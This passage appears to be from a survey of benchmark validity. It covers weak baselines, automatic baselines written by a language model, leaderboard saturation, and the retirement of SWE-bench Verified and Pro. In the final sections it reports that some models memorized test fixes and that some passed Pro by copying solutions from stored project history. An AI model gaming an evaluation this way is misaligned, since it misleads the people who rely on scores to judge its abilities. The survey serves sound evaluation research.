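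Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six major conferences up to 2024. They searched for papers by keyword, screened them with a language model and had 29 experts read those that remained. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with people, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Neither figure measures how many benchmark designers tried a trivial predictor or a withheld-input baseline, the simple checks that exposed the problems in TruthfulQA and τ-bench.

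### Weak baselines

Engineers predict how air or water will move by solving partial differential equations, usually with numerical methods that divide space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce answers faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve an equation of this kind and compared its speed or cost with that of a standard method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular type already known to be slower than standard methods at this task. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. They then checked whether each of the 76 had met two conditions for a fair comparison:

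1. The two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. The standard method was an efficient one for that equation.

To see why the first condition matters, suppose a neural network gives a rough answer in 2 seconds, and a standard method gives an equally rough answer in 1 second on a coarse grid. The network is half as fast, but it would seem 50 times as fast if a paper compared it with the standard method on a fine grid, where that method takes 100 seconds and gives a more accurate answer.

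Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one condition, 14 passed both and two were doubtful. Of the 60, 25 used an inefficient standard method, and the other 35 failed only the accuracy condition. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim counted a condition as met when they were unsure, so in that respect the 79% may be too low. However, they had to judge which methods were efficient, and their search may have missed papers that few others cite.

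A baseline can also be weak because its score is out of date. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers and, where possible, compared them with earlier results for the same method and dataset. Of the results compared, 16.8% were significantly worse than a value already in the literature.

Only 16.8% of results are out of date, while 67.1% of papers have at least one such result, but the two figures are compatible. If a paper contains six independent results, each with a 16.8% chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.832⁶, or about 67%. Papers with more baselines are therefore more likely to count as having a problem, even though they give readers more information.

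Many of the outdated scores were far too low. In 38.5% of cases, a better score that another paper had already reached with the same method closed at least half of the gap between the reported baseline and the best score by any method. For example, if the reported baseline is 80% and the best score is 88%, an earlier score of 84% closes half of the gap.

These counts could be too high or too low. In a manual check of ten papers, 99.2% of the results the program extracted were correct, but it had found only 63.9% of those it should have, so it probably missed some better earlier values. On the other hand, it matched methods by name, and two networks called GCN may differ in design. It also compared each result with the highest one on record, which is likely to be partly due to luck. If neither result had a standard deviation, it treated any difference as significant.

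### What a weak baseline proves

A claim based on a weak baseline is unsupported, but it may still be true. McGreivy and Hakim reran comparisons from ten of the papers with stronger baselines. In seven cases, the standard method outperformed machine learning. One network reported to be 24 times as fast as the standard method was actually 10 times slower, as was another reported to be 1,000 times as fast. In the other three cases, machine learning still outperformed the standard method, but by less than reported. Two reported thousandfold speed-ups shrank to sevenfold, which could still be very useful to an engineer.

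McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers about equations in one or two dimensions on simple shapes. Standard methods may have a smaller advantage on harder problems, where nobody has made the same check, so we can't conclude that 70% of the claims with weak baselines are false.

Researchers may also leave out a comparison because their method would lose. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, and they assume the researchers knew that standard methods were faster. Only seven of these papers reported the difference in speed, five of them in the abstract. In the main group of 76 papers, 61 reported their advantage in the abstract. That contrast is partly due to selection, since a paper had to report a comparison to enter the main group. But seven out of 60 is low by itself, and it suggests that a survey of published comparisons will overstate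 how often new methods win.

### Baselines written by a language model

The most direct way to check a paper with a doubtful baseline is to build a better baseline, which usually takes time and expert knowledge, as it did for gene perturbations. In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues reported an attempt to automate this work, which they suggest could help with peer review.

The researchers collected 36 prediction tasks from open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper introduced or applied a deep-learning method. The tasks included predicting how well substances dissolve, how strongly drugs bind to proteins and, from recordings of nerve signals, how much force a finger exerts. AI programs screened the papers and prepared the tasks, and the researchers checked that the tasks were suitable.

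For each task, Ellington and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 5 a description, the training data, and the test inputs without answers. The model had to write one program that trained a baseline and made predictions. The program could run for up to 30 minutes on four processors, with no graphics processor, internet access or pretrained networks. They repeated this five times per task and used the median score.

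### Simple baseline strength

The 36 tasks use different metrics, so Ellington and colleagues converted each score into a fraction they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (deep model's score − trivial score)

This is the skill formula from the Finley case, with the deep model's score in place of a perfect score, so a strength of 1 means the baseline ties the deep model. If the baseline scores 0.88, the deep model 0.90 and the trivial predictor 0.50, the strength is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95. If only the trivial predictor's score changes, to 0.80, the strength falls to 0.08/0.10 = 0.80.

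A baseline's strength on the 36 tasks depends considerably on the choice of trivial predictor. On a task about how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's answers had a correlation of 0.862 with the measurements, and the deep model's had a correlation of 0.973. A baseline with a correlation of 0.95 would have a strength of 0.79. On several other tasks that use correlation, the trivial score is set at 0, which would give the same baseline a strength of 0.98.

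A baseline can also have a high strength and still be much less accurate than the deep model. On a task about the energies of metal clusters, the trivial predictor had an average error of 913 units and the deep model had an error of 41. A baseline with an error of 82, twice the deep model's, would have a strength of (913 − 82)/(913 − 41), or 0.95. That difference in error would matter to a chemist who needs precise energies.

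### How the automatic baselines did

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the median baseline matched or beat the deep model's published score.

The mean is lower because the baselines did poorly on a few tasks. Six had a strength below one half:

- how molecules attach to catalysts
- which mutations in promoters, the DNA regions that switch genes on, change gene activity
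- the energies of one particular molecule, DHA
- the energies of different molecular shapes
- where proteins are found in a cell
- whether strands of DNA bind to each other

In all six, the inputs were raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or the coordinates of atoms, rather than ready-made columns of measurements. But the baselines matched or nearly matched the deep model on some other tasks with similar inputs, including one about how RNA folds. A low strength is about as hard to interpret as a tie, because the task may need a specialised network, or the baseline may have been poor, since it was a single program with a 30-minute limit.

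Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions because the program crashed, nearly always from an ordinary bug. Ellington and colleagues left these attempts out of the medians. Counting them as zero would lower the mean strength to 79.6% but leave the median at 95.5%. Leaving them out seems reasonable, since a person would fix the bug and try again, but it makes some results fragile. Four of the five attempts failed on one task, and three of the five failed on each of two others that were among the six weakest.

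Successful attempts at the same task usually gave similar results, with a median range of 0.10. Among attempts that reported a validation score, keeping the one with the highest score rather than the median attempt raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.92, close to the 0.93 for the best attempts in hindsight.

### More computing time and less information

Ellington and colleagues tested larger budgets on nine tasks, four of them from the original 36. They chose tasks that ran quickly and varied in difficulty.

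| Budget | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| One program, 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One program, 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five programs by validation score | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Up to five hours of revision | 0.96 |

The results suggest that revising a program helps more than running it for longer, but with only nine tasks, none of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. The conditions also differed because the task descriptions usually included the deep model's published score in the 150-minute runs and both kinds of revision, but hid it in the other runs. In two of the five-hour attempts, the language model used published scores to estimate how well its own predictions would do.

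A second experiment on the nine tasks removed information step by step:

| Information given to the language model | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper and all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract and all training data | 0.83 |
| All training data, no text from the paper | 0.82 |
| Abstract and half of the training data | 0.80 |
| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
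| Abstract only | 0.00 |
| Column names and the required format only | 0.00 |

Reading the paper made little difference on most tasks, so the language model was probably not just copying published methods. Only the last three results are significantly different from the first.

Set-up instructions could still be essential. On the finger-force task, the median strength was 1.01 in the main experiment but only 0.15 in the second, even with the full paper. The second experiment left out the original instruction to use a separate model for each person and direction of movement. A weak automatic baseline may therefore reflect an incomplete task description, which someone who knows the field could correct.

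### Were the baselines simple?

The instructions called for "a reasonable baseline model", which did not have to be simple. The language model could train neural networks, and 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a software library used mainly for that purpose. Boosted trees appeared in 85 programs.

Limits on time and hardware meant that the baselines used little computation, but such models can still be complicated. Each program also got only one attempt, which left little opportunity for the careful tuning that a strong baseline normally needs. A tie in this study shows that a modest program can reach the published score without pretrained networks or a graphics processor, but not whether a linear model or another well-understood method could do the same. Separate results for the programs without neural networks would help answer that question.

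### Three possible sources of bias

The language model may have had unfair help. In every attempt in the main experiment, it read a task description, and at least 23 of the 36 descriptions gave the deep model's published score. This probably didn't matter much, because knowing that score does not reveal the test answers, and the language model could run its program only once, so it could not keep revising until it reached the score. Ellington and colleagues also searched the programs and found none that used the published score.

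Memorization is harder to rule out, since Claude Opus 5 may have seen some of the papers or datasets during training. In the experiment with reduced information, where it had only the abstract and the labels that identify each test row, the median strength was 0.00, which suggests that it could not recall the answers. It might still have remembered which methods work well on a dataset, but this experiment would not have detected that, because such knowledge helps only when there is data to train on.

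The most serious problem is that Ellington and colleagues compared new baselines with published scores without rerunning the deep models. The source papers had evaluated 16 of the tasks on several splits of the data, but the automatic baselines used only one split. For 13 of these tasks, the published score was a single number, sometimes an average over the splits. An easy split could therefore make a baseline look as good as the deep model. Some papers did not describe their splits fully, so the reconstructed task may also have been easier or harder than the original. The comparison could also favour the deep models, whose developers may have spent far more time and computing power on tuning.

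The 12 ties are therefore good reasons to examine those papers more closely, but they don't prove that the deep models add nothing. They also don't show that 12 papers lacked an adequate baseline, since a paper may already have reported a simple method that did well. We can't generalize the share of ties, one in three, to science as a whole, because Ellington and colleagues took the first set of papers they found that covered enough fields and journals, and all of those papers had public data. Running each deep model and its automatic baseline on the same splits would show which ties are real.

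## What leaderboards show about saturation

A leaderboard is a public table of many systems' scores on one benchmark, so researchers can use it to look for ties without running experiments. Akhtar and colleagues did this for 60 text benchmarks for language models, which they found mainly in large AI developers' reports. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top five scores.

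### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of test items, *n*, with a smaller "effective" number, √*n*.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap: *SE* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]
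4. Divide the gap by the standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: *S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if *S* is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best system scores 90% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%. The effective size is √1,000, or 31.6, and the standard error is √[(0.09 + 0.1056)/31.6], or 7.9 points. *R* is 2/7.9 = 0.25 and *S* is 0.94, which is very high saturation. If the calculation uses all 1,000 items instead of the effective size, the standard error is 1.4 points, *R* is 1.43 and *S* is 0.13, which is low saturation.

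Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* instead of the full test size *n* because test sizes range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands. With the full size, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. But a large test can detect small differences. Some reduction makes sense when questions are related, as on the reading test DROP. Accounting for that only tripled DROP's standard error, but using √*n* instead would make it almost ten times as large.

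Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks in detail. The last column below repeats their calculation with the full test size:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published *S* | *S* with the full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
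| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The published method is so conservative that even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is not statistically significant (*R* = 1.23, below the usual threshold of 1.96). With the full test size, *R* is 8.7.

Akhtar and colleagues found the same problem across the whole collection in their own sensitivity check. They sort the 60 benchmarks into five categories, from very low to very high saturation, and only 18.3% stayed in the same category when they used the full test size. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated.

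The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has an *S* of 0.99 even though its top systems score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but they still count LiveBench as saturated.

### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Using the full test size would lower every benchmark's index and so probably reduce the count.

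A different definition of saturation can lead to a very different result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared the best model with the median one and excluded only four benchmarks because the gap was too small. Both studies can be right, since the top five systems may be tied while a typical system is far behind.

Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the benchmark properties together, though both results are weaker than they sound. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. The paper's text says this trend is not statistically significant, but its abstract says only that saturation rates increase with age. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, describes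 the trend as suggestive rather than as a law of benchmark ageing.

The result for test size follows partly from the formula. With top scores of 90% and 88%, *S* is 0.98 for a test with 100 items and 0.52 for one with 100,000. Larger tests would therefore tend to have lower saturation even if the models' scores followed the same pattern on every benchmark.

Developers sometimes keep test questions private to stop models from training on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and their conference slides list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth. But only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%, so the study can't rule out a large benefit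 or a large harm from keeping test questions private.

The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that have a fixed set of answers and 31 that have free-form ones, and it also showed no meaningful difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less prone to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and several, such as BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after years of use. The abstract presents expert curation as a source of resilience, but the main text says only that it may help. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison difficult. Experts may also write harder questions, in which case a crowdsourced benchmark of equal difficulty might last just as long.

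### Ties between coding agents

The saturation index compares systems as if they had been tested on different items. Some leaderboards publish each system's result on every item, which allows a more precise paired comparison. One is the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A coding agent (a language model with a program that lets it read files and run commands) writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check it.

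*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 134 entries on this leaderboard. The top two each solved 396 problems. The top ten all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between them. Among the top thirty, no entry differed significantly from the one ranked next to it.

Comparing neighbours is a demanding test because the typical gap between them was one problem, and a crowded leaderboard will always have close neighbours. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons. On a larger set of 2,294 SWE-bench problems, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a milder problem on MMLU-Pro, where four of the nine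 neighbouring pairs in the top ten were too close to separate reliably.

Dropping the problems on which all the leading systems get the same result makes the differences between them look larger without making them more certain. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 problems that distinguished the top twenty, the spread of scores in the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Systems next to each other in the ranking still did not differ significantly, because a paired test already ignores problems on which both systems get the same result.

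### How pass/fail scoring hides differences

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of the saturation seen in these ties comes from the scoring rather than from tasks having become too easy. Most agent benchmarks record only whether an attempt passed, which causes two problems.

Tests sometimes accept wrong answers, and these errors can be larger than the gaps between systems. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. After this correction, the group of agents indistinguishable from the leader shrank from 23 of the top 30 to five, although neighbouring agents were still tied.

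Pass/fail scoring also gives no credit for doing better than the required standard. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks with a measurable result, such as the speed of a program. If *J* is the agent's result, *J*₀ a weak reference and *J*₁ a strong one:

score = log(*J* / *J*₀) / log(*J*₁ / *J*₀), limited to the range from 0 to 3

Suppose the original program handles 100 requests a second and an expert's version handles 200. An agent scores 0.58 if its version handles 150, 1 if it handles 200, 2 if it handles 400, and 3 if it handles 800 or more. With pass/fail scoring against the expert's version, the agent at 150 fails and all the others get the same score. An invalid solution scores 0 however fast it is.

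The logarithm gives equal credit for every doubling and does not depend on the unit of measurement. The upper limit stops any one task from dominating the average. Without it, a single task in one benchmark would have made up a third of the total score, because the expert had improved on the original program by only 0.1%.

Dong and colleagues rescored existing results both ways and counted how many tiers the top ten formed. A tier is a group of systems that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the group's leader, so more tiers mean a more informative ranking.

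| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the strong reference | Tiers with pass/fail scoring | Tiers with graded scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software, seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

The clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, which uses the median human contestant as its strong reference. Five models beat that contestant on 39 of the 40 problems, so the top ten look equal under pass/fail scoring, though graded scoring separates them.

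Raising the pass mark separates models less well than graded scoring does. When Dong and colleagues required a win against the best human contestant, the newer top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem. Graded scoring produced two tiers among the older top ten and three among the newer. Harder benchmarks usually also have new tasks, and the experiment did not test the effect of adding them.

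The results don't establish how much real saturation is due to pass/fail scoring. ALE-Bench officially uses contest scores, and Dong and colleagues created its saturation by changing the scoring rule. MLE-bench officially uses pass/fail scoring but still separated its top systems, and switching to graded scoring made the benchmark slightly less informative. SWE-bench Verified has real ties, but a sample of 30 of its tasks included none with a quantity to grade, since a bug fix usually either works or doesn't.

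Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, lies between these cases. In 18 of its 89 tasks, the test measures a quantity, compares it with a threshold and then discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models, three times each, and kept the measurements. Pass/fail scoring could not separate three of the models. But on one task that all three always passed, Claude Opus 5 had a median speed-up of 10.9 times, while the other two had 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution.

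Across all 13 tasks, grading had only a small advantage over pass/fail scoring. It separated four of the six pairs of models instead of three, and the additional separation was borderline. Whether the extra speed matters also depends on the user. Someone who needs an answer within a second may not care whether it takes half a second or a twentieth of a second.

Models' written solutions may contain further information. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model compared pairs of correct solutions to questions that the best older models had all answered correctly. These comparisons predicted how well newer models would do on harder questions, with 5.3 times less squared error than a rule that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That rule is easy to beat, since new models are usually better than old ones. Even so, the comparisons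 failed to beat it in four of ten periods tested in mathematics and science, including early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared.

Models can also tie because a benchmark has few questions at the level of difficulty where they differ. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions were spread very unevenly between easy and hard. If most questions are easy, two models may look equal on average even though one is much better at hard questions.

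### Ties at the top and ties with a baseline

All this evidence concerns leading systems that tie with one another. The earlier sections described a different condition, in which a simple baseline ties with the best system. A benchmark can have either condition without the other, which gives four combinations:

| Top systems | Simple baseline | What the scores suggest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
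| Differ | Far behind | The benchmark can rank strong systems, and something they add to the baseline helps | The social-network dataset pokec-regions, where GAT was well ahead of both GCN and fixed features |
| Differ | Level with the best, or ahead | The ranking may be real, but no system has shown that its complexity is worthwhile | On GraphBench's Bluesky task, the networks' errors differed, but fixed features had a lower error than all of them |
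| Tied | Far behind | The leading systems are better than the baseline, but the benchmark can't rank them | Probably SWE-bench Verified, where entries solved between 2 and 396 problems |
| Tied | Level with the best | The benchmark shows no benefit from anything beyond the baseline | Several older graph datasets, where retuned networks rival newer designs and fixed features match them |

If the top systems tie but the baseline is far behind, designers can add items, improve the tests or grade the results more finely. The benchmark can still be used to check whether a new, cheaper system belongs in the leading group. If the baseline ties as well, adding items may only measure the tie more precisely, so researchers first need to find out whether the cause is an easy dataset, a shortcut or poor training.

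If the top systems score differently but the simple baseline matches the best of them, retiring the benchmark would be a mistake because it can still separate methods. The next step is to tune the more elaborate methods better or test them on data known to require what they add.

The saturation index does not distinguish between these combinations, because it uses only the highest score, the fifth-highest score and the test size. Suppose that on two benchmarks with 1,000 items each, the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. *S* is 0.94 for both, even if a logistic regression scores 60% on one and 89% on the other. Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper but not the score of any simple baseline, so their data do not show how many of the 29 saturated benchmarks a simple method could also solve. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*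 (2026) makes the related criticism that comparing leaderboard scores does not directly diagnose what in a dataset causes saturation.

The lowest entries on a leaderboard are a poor substitute for a baseline. They may be old or untuned systems, and their low scores are weak evidence of what a careful simple method could achieve. SWE-bench Verified is therefore only a probable example of its combination.

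A low score may also come from a grading error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a general-purpose agent that scored 13 points below an agent built for an airline benchmark. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, so the leaderboard recorded about half its attempts as failures. Once those attempts were graded, the overall gap disappeared.

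High scores from weak systems can still be informative. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on SNIPS, a dataset in which models sort digital assistant commands into seven types. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4%, despite doing very poorly on most of the study's other datasets, and 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. This suggests that SNIPS requires little of the ability that distinguishes the models on other datasets, although a trained word-counting classifier would test this more directly.

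The right simple baseline is less obvious for many language-model benchmarks. Ellington and colleagues' automatic baselines learn from labelled training data, which these benchmarks often lack. Possible baselines include a smaller language model, a model without access to the question and an agent that does nothing, but each tests something different.

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, publishes a separate leaderboard on which every language model runs in the same minimal program, with no special tools. This gives a common reference for judging the more elaborate programs that companies build around their models. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, depending on the program around it. But because the minimal program still uses a large language model, its results can't show whether a problem needs one.

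Baselines can also reveal problems before the leading systems improve enough to tie. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents have to reproduce the results of 45 published papers by running their code. After agents reached near-perfect accuracy, the researchers found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, including answers that agents could read from files already in the folder. They argue that weaker agents would not have got far enough to expose these problems. But a baseline that could read the files and not run code might have found many of the shortcuts before the benchmark's release.

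## How benchmarks have been retired

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version of an older benchmark. Leading coding agents tie on its 500 software problems. OpenAI abandoned it after 18 months and recommended a successor, then withdrew that recommendation within five months.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, asks models to resolve bug reports and requests that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. A model never sees the tests that its fix has to pass. Some check that the problem is gone, while regression tests check that everything else still works. But many tests rejected correct fixes, and many reports left out essential details. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for a new version, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a more reliable measure.

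### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models' exposure to the answers during training.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

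| Fault | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the task does not mention | 49 | The tests import a function by a name that a programmer could not know |
| Tests check features that the task does not mention | 26 | The task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 7 | |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems the engineers examined, which o3 often failed. Such problems are more likely to have tests that reject correct answers, because those tests make models fail. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the engineers did not examine the other 362. The selection would also have missed most tests that accept wrong answers, since o3 would usually have passed them.

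If the 82 problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best so far. That could explain the slowdown. But GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around that time.

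OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash gave the changed lines of one fix, with line numbers, after receiving only the problem's ID. This test works like a withheld-input baseline, because nobody could solve a problem from its ID without having seen it before. In other cases GPT-5 gave hints. Because it could see the correct fix, OpenAI used another model to check that the hints didn't reveal too much.

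These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores. OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. The examples don't support a conclusion that strong, but they do make a lead of one or two points very hard to interpret.

### The successor's faults

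OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Asked the same questions about Pro, models had shown fewer and milder signs of memorization, and none had reproduced a complete fix. These results were evidence about leakage and did not address the quality of Pro's tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

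The day after OpenAI's announcement, an independent auditor who had checked 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks warned developers not to switch to Pro. The most common problem was that tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another task used a version of some software in which "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of". The tests required the wrong behaviour, so a correct program would fail. A second auditor checked every task and judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to the Pro project.

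OpenAI published its own audit in July, after the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened the tasks and models' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated the suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task.

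| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total problems | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose problems for review | o3 often failed them | A filter flagged them |
| Problems reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed problems | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

As a share of the whole benchmark, known faults are about twice as common on Pro, although the Pro audit searched more widely. A reader who compared only the headline figures, 59.4% and "about 30%" for Pro, would think that Pro had fewer faults.

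The figures for Pro are uncertain too. The engineers first judged each task themselves, but they could consult the filter's analysis before choosing a label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. OpenAI could have mixed in some tasks that the filter had passed, without telling the engineers which ones, to measure how often the engineers called a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

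The faults held models back, but the 80.3% score also includes passes on broken tasks. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, or 65.9% of the benchmark. A model that scored 80.3% had passed about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those were broken. Some of the tests accepted incomplete work, and a model could also pass by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement.

Some models cheated more directly, by copying the correct solution from a project's stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found this copying and had already dropped Pro from its index of coding agents in June. Replacing Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored 31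 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

OpenAI's timing attracted suspicion because Grok 4.5, a rival model, had just overtaken it. A Chinese news item, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), reported the complaint that OpenAI was changing the test because it had lost. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the earlier outside audits are good evidence that the faults were real. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore cannot check the verdicts or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

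### Criteria for retirement

A year earlier, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a procedure for such decisions. It lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark, as flexible guidance without fixed thresholds. The last column applies this list to the two coding benchmarks.

| Criterion | Meaning | SWE-bench Verified and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are near the ceiling | Likely on Verified, unclear on Pro because models passed broken tasks |
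| Contamination | Models have memorized test material | Strong evidence on Verified, weaker on Pro |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a shortcut | No evidence |
| Annotation errors | Many answers or labels are wrong | At least 82 faulty problems on Verified, 200 to 249 on Pro |
| Task obsolescence | The task is solved or no longer matters | No, since programmers still need to fix bugs |
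| Invalidated assumptions | The benchmark relies on a simplification that no longer holds | Yes, since a project's own tests do not accept every correct fix |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | No evidence |

A benchmark can be retired fully or partially. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that bias or contamination may need only partial retirement, such as removing leaked items, while an obsolete task or a failed assumption usually calls for full retirement. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are and how much they matter.

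Partial retirement would have been practical for Pro. Removing all 286 flagged tasks would have left 445, and the standard error for a model that scores 80% would have grown only from 1.5 to 1.9 points. However, the remaining tasks could still have leaked, and the filter may have missed some faults.

The case for full retirement is stronger for Verified, because nobody knows how many of the remaining 418 problems the models have memorized. Removing the 82 faulty problems could also leave little room for improvement. The best entries on the public leaderboard solved 396 problems, and if none of those were faulty, their score would rise from 79.2% to 94.7%.

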